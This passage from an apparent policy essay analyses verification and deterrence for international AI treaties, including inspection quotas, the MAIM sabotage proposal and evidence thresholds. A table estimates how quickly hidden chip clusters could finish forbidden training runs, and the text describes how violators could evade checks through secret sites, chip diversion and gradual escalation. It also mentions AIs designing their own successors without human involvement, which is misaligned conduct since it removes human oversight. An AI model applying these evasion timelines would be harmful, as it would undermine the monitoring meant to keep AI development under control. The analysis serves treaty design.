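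Daley describes both numbers, three visits and seven, as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should live with. No seismologist had worked out that three were enough or that seven were necessary. A hypothetical case shows why science could not settle the number. Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and one is a secret test. Inspectors who pick sites at random would have a 6% chance of finding it with three visits and a 14% chance with seven. Better seismographs would help them choose sites, but a government would still have to weigh the remaining risk of missing a test against the secrets it would give away by admitting inspectors.

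The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and they never agreed on a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

The limit of 20 inspections a year in the AI drafts is a political choice. The introduction to the annotated treaty describes many of its figures as guesses that need further study. Study would help, but China and the United States could agree on every technical fact and still want different limits, because they have different secrets to protect and different fears about being deceived. The meaning of "credible evidence" is also a political choice, which the drafts postpone by using a term both sides can accept.

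Daley expects AI to make this bargain harder in one respect, because the software that helps inspectors recognise a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from the same data, such as how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. A state may therefore respond to better monitoring by offering less access. In the US-China agreement that Daley uses as a test case, the two sides would decide what counts as a significant breach, and what the consequences would be, before either knew whether it would be the accuser or the accused.

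### Sabotage without a tribunal

Another approach requires no agreed standard of evidence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which major powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's project to build an AI that could dominate them, and fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from trying. The paper presents MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist between states and suggests ways to make it more stable.

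Under MAIM, a threatened state acts when it judges for itself that a project is an imminent danger. It can begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and eventually strike the project's data centre. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one activity that would clearly justify disruption: a large fleet of AIs designing their own successors without human involvement. They recommend talks, transparency and inspections to clarify the other limits over time.

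In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states cannot see each other's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and be invisible from above. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers needed much less hardware than their American competitors. Progress could also be too fast, or spread over too many laboratories, for spies to follow. Arnold also worries about false alarms. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence and attack.

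Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing towards superintelligence and would exist whether or not anyone endorsed MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the dangers, but it does not show that the threat works when visibility is poor. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a rival may not know about a secret training run. A vague red line does not deter much if crossing it is also hard to see.

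MAIM has no single standard of evidence, because the confidence a state needs before it attacks depends on what the attack would do. Suppose, using invented ratios, that missing a real bid for dominance would be ten times as bad as causing a glitch in an innocent project's training software. A state that compared only those two harms would act once it was more than 9% confident that the bid was real (1 ÷ 11). If the attack were instead a missile strike, and a mistaken strike were nine times as bad as missing a real bid because it might start a nuclear war, the state would need to be 90% confident.

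A very low bar for attacking would also fail to deter cheating. If a state would attack at a 9% chance of cheating and already thought the chance was 10%, it would attack without any new evidence. The threat would then give its rival no reason to comply and a strong reason to protect its data centres. The inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could help states distinguish projects within the limits from those that exceed them.

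Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or continues and is sabotaged. Better evidence would not solve this problem. If sabotage had an 80% chance of success and did no other damage, racing would still offer a 20% chance of winning, while holding back would offer none. To deter a state, racing must therefore bring some further disadvantage. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the expense of protecting a project and the harsher measures that would follow if the state pressed on. These could be enough to deter a state with only a modest hope of winning, but a state that expected victory to bring lasting dominance might accept them.

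Protecting AI projects from sabotage also removes the mildest responses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if they became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. The responder would again have a single drastic sanction that it would use only if it were nearly certain of a violation.

A state's protection of its AI project is, by itself, weak evidence of its intentions. An honest laboratory worried about theft might choose much the same defences as a dishonest one worried about sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, observes that security must be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to see in and interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state would reveal its intentions if it protected its project and also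 rejected negotiation, and that combination may be enough.

A violator might also advance so gradually that no single step seems worth a confrontation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, calls this salami-slicing and gives the example of slowly increasing the size of training runs. Delaney thinks small acts of sabotage could counter it by warning a rival where the limits are before anyone fires a missile. With the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that such attacks or threats would delay AI by at least six months. Delaney gets this figure by multiplying three personal judgments: a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60% chance that it would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

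Great powers sometimes threaten each other's AI companies based on evidence they do not share, as Washington did when it accused Moonshot. Trade blacklisting is much less severe than sabotage, though, and even blacklisting was much easier to threaten than to impose.

### Whether the responses would come in time

A response also has to arrive before the violator completes a forbidden training run. The following table, which is not from any of the proposals, estimates how long that would take on a hidden cluster. It uses the annotated treaty's figure of 990 trillion operations per second for an H100 and assumes that training uses half of that capacity. The first run just reaches the treaties' limit, and the second is a hundred times larger.

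| Hidden computing power, in H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 months | 64 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 23 days |

If a member asked for clarification, waited the full five days for an answer and then requested an inspection, inspectors would reach the site on the sixth day at the earliest, plus any time the council took to approve the visit. That is too late to interrupt the smaller run at a site with 10,000 chips. Both drafts let the member save five days by requesting the inspection immediately, but two days would still be very tight.

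Missing such a run may not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit low. It is below the computing power used to train several leading models of 2025, so a state that slightly exceeded it would not gain a decisive lead. The larger runs matter more, and the deadlines are short enough for most of those. The deadlines are also short compared with the six to twelve months that Gan's illustrative model of a pause gives a country to respond to a secret advance.

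However, the deadlines start only when somebody becomes suspicious, which could take much longer than the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that states might submit and check declarations every few months or every few days, with costs rising roughly in proportion to the frequency. If checks took place every three months, a state could secretly divert 100,000 declared chips and finish the larger run before the next check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that near-real-time monitoring would leave a state perhaps only hours to complete its decisive move. Such monitoring works only for chips with the equipment attached, so it favours violators with secret sites over those that misuse declared ones.

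The available time would also shrink if AI methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 100,000 chips 23 days would take the same chips less than three days two years later. This is why both drafts restrict research as well as hardware, although a research ban is even harder to verify.

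Switching off declared chips is the fastest of the milder measures, and an inspection can reach a hidden site within days if the council agrees. Measures that depend on a finding of guilt are slower because neither draft gives the council a deadline for deciding whether a violation occurred. An accused state could answer every question on the fifth day, admit inspectors it had helped to choose, dispute their findings and continue its training run elsewhere. Scher and colleagues rely on the threat of force during that delay. The agreement could instead set a deadline after which the suspect must pause its large training runs until the council decides. This would carry much less risk of war, though it would not stop hidden sites from running.

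Hendrycks and Khoja note that most projections allow months to years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time for sabotage. David Abecassis, who co-wrote MIRI's draft, has argued that the transition could take only days to weeks. In that case, a state that waited for good evidence would probably act too late, but acting sooner would often mean attacking the wrong project.
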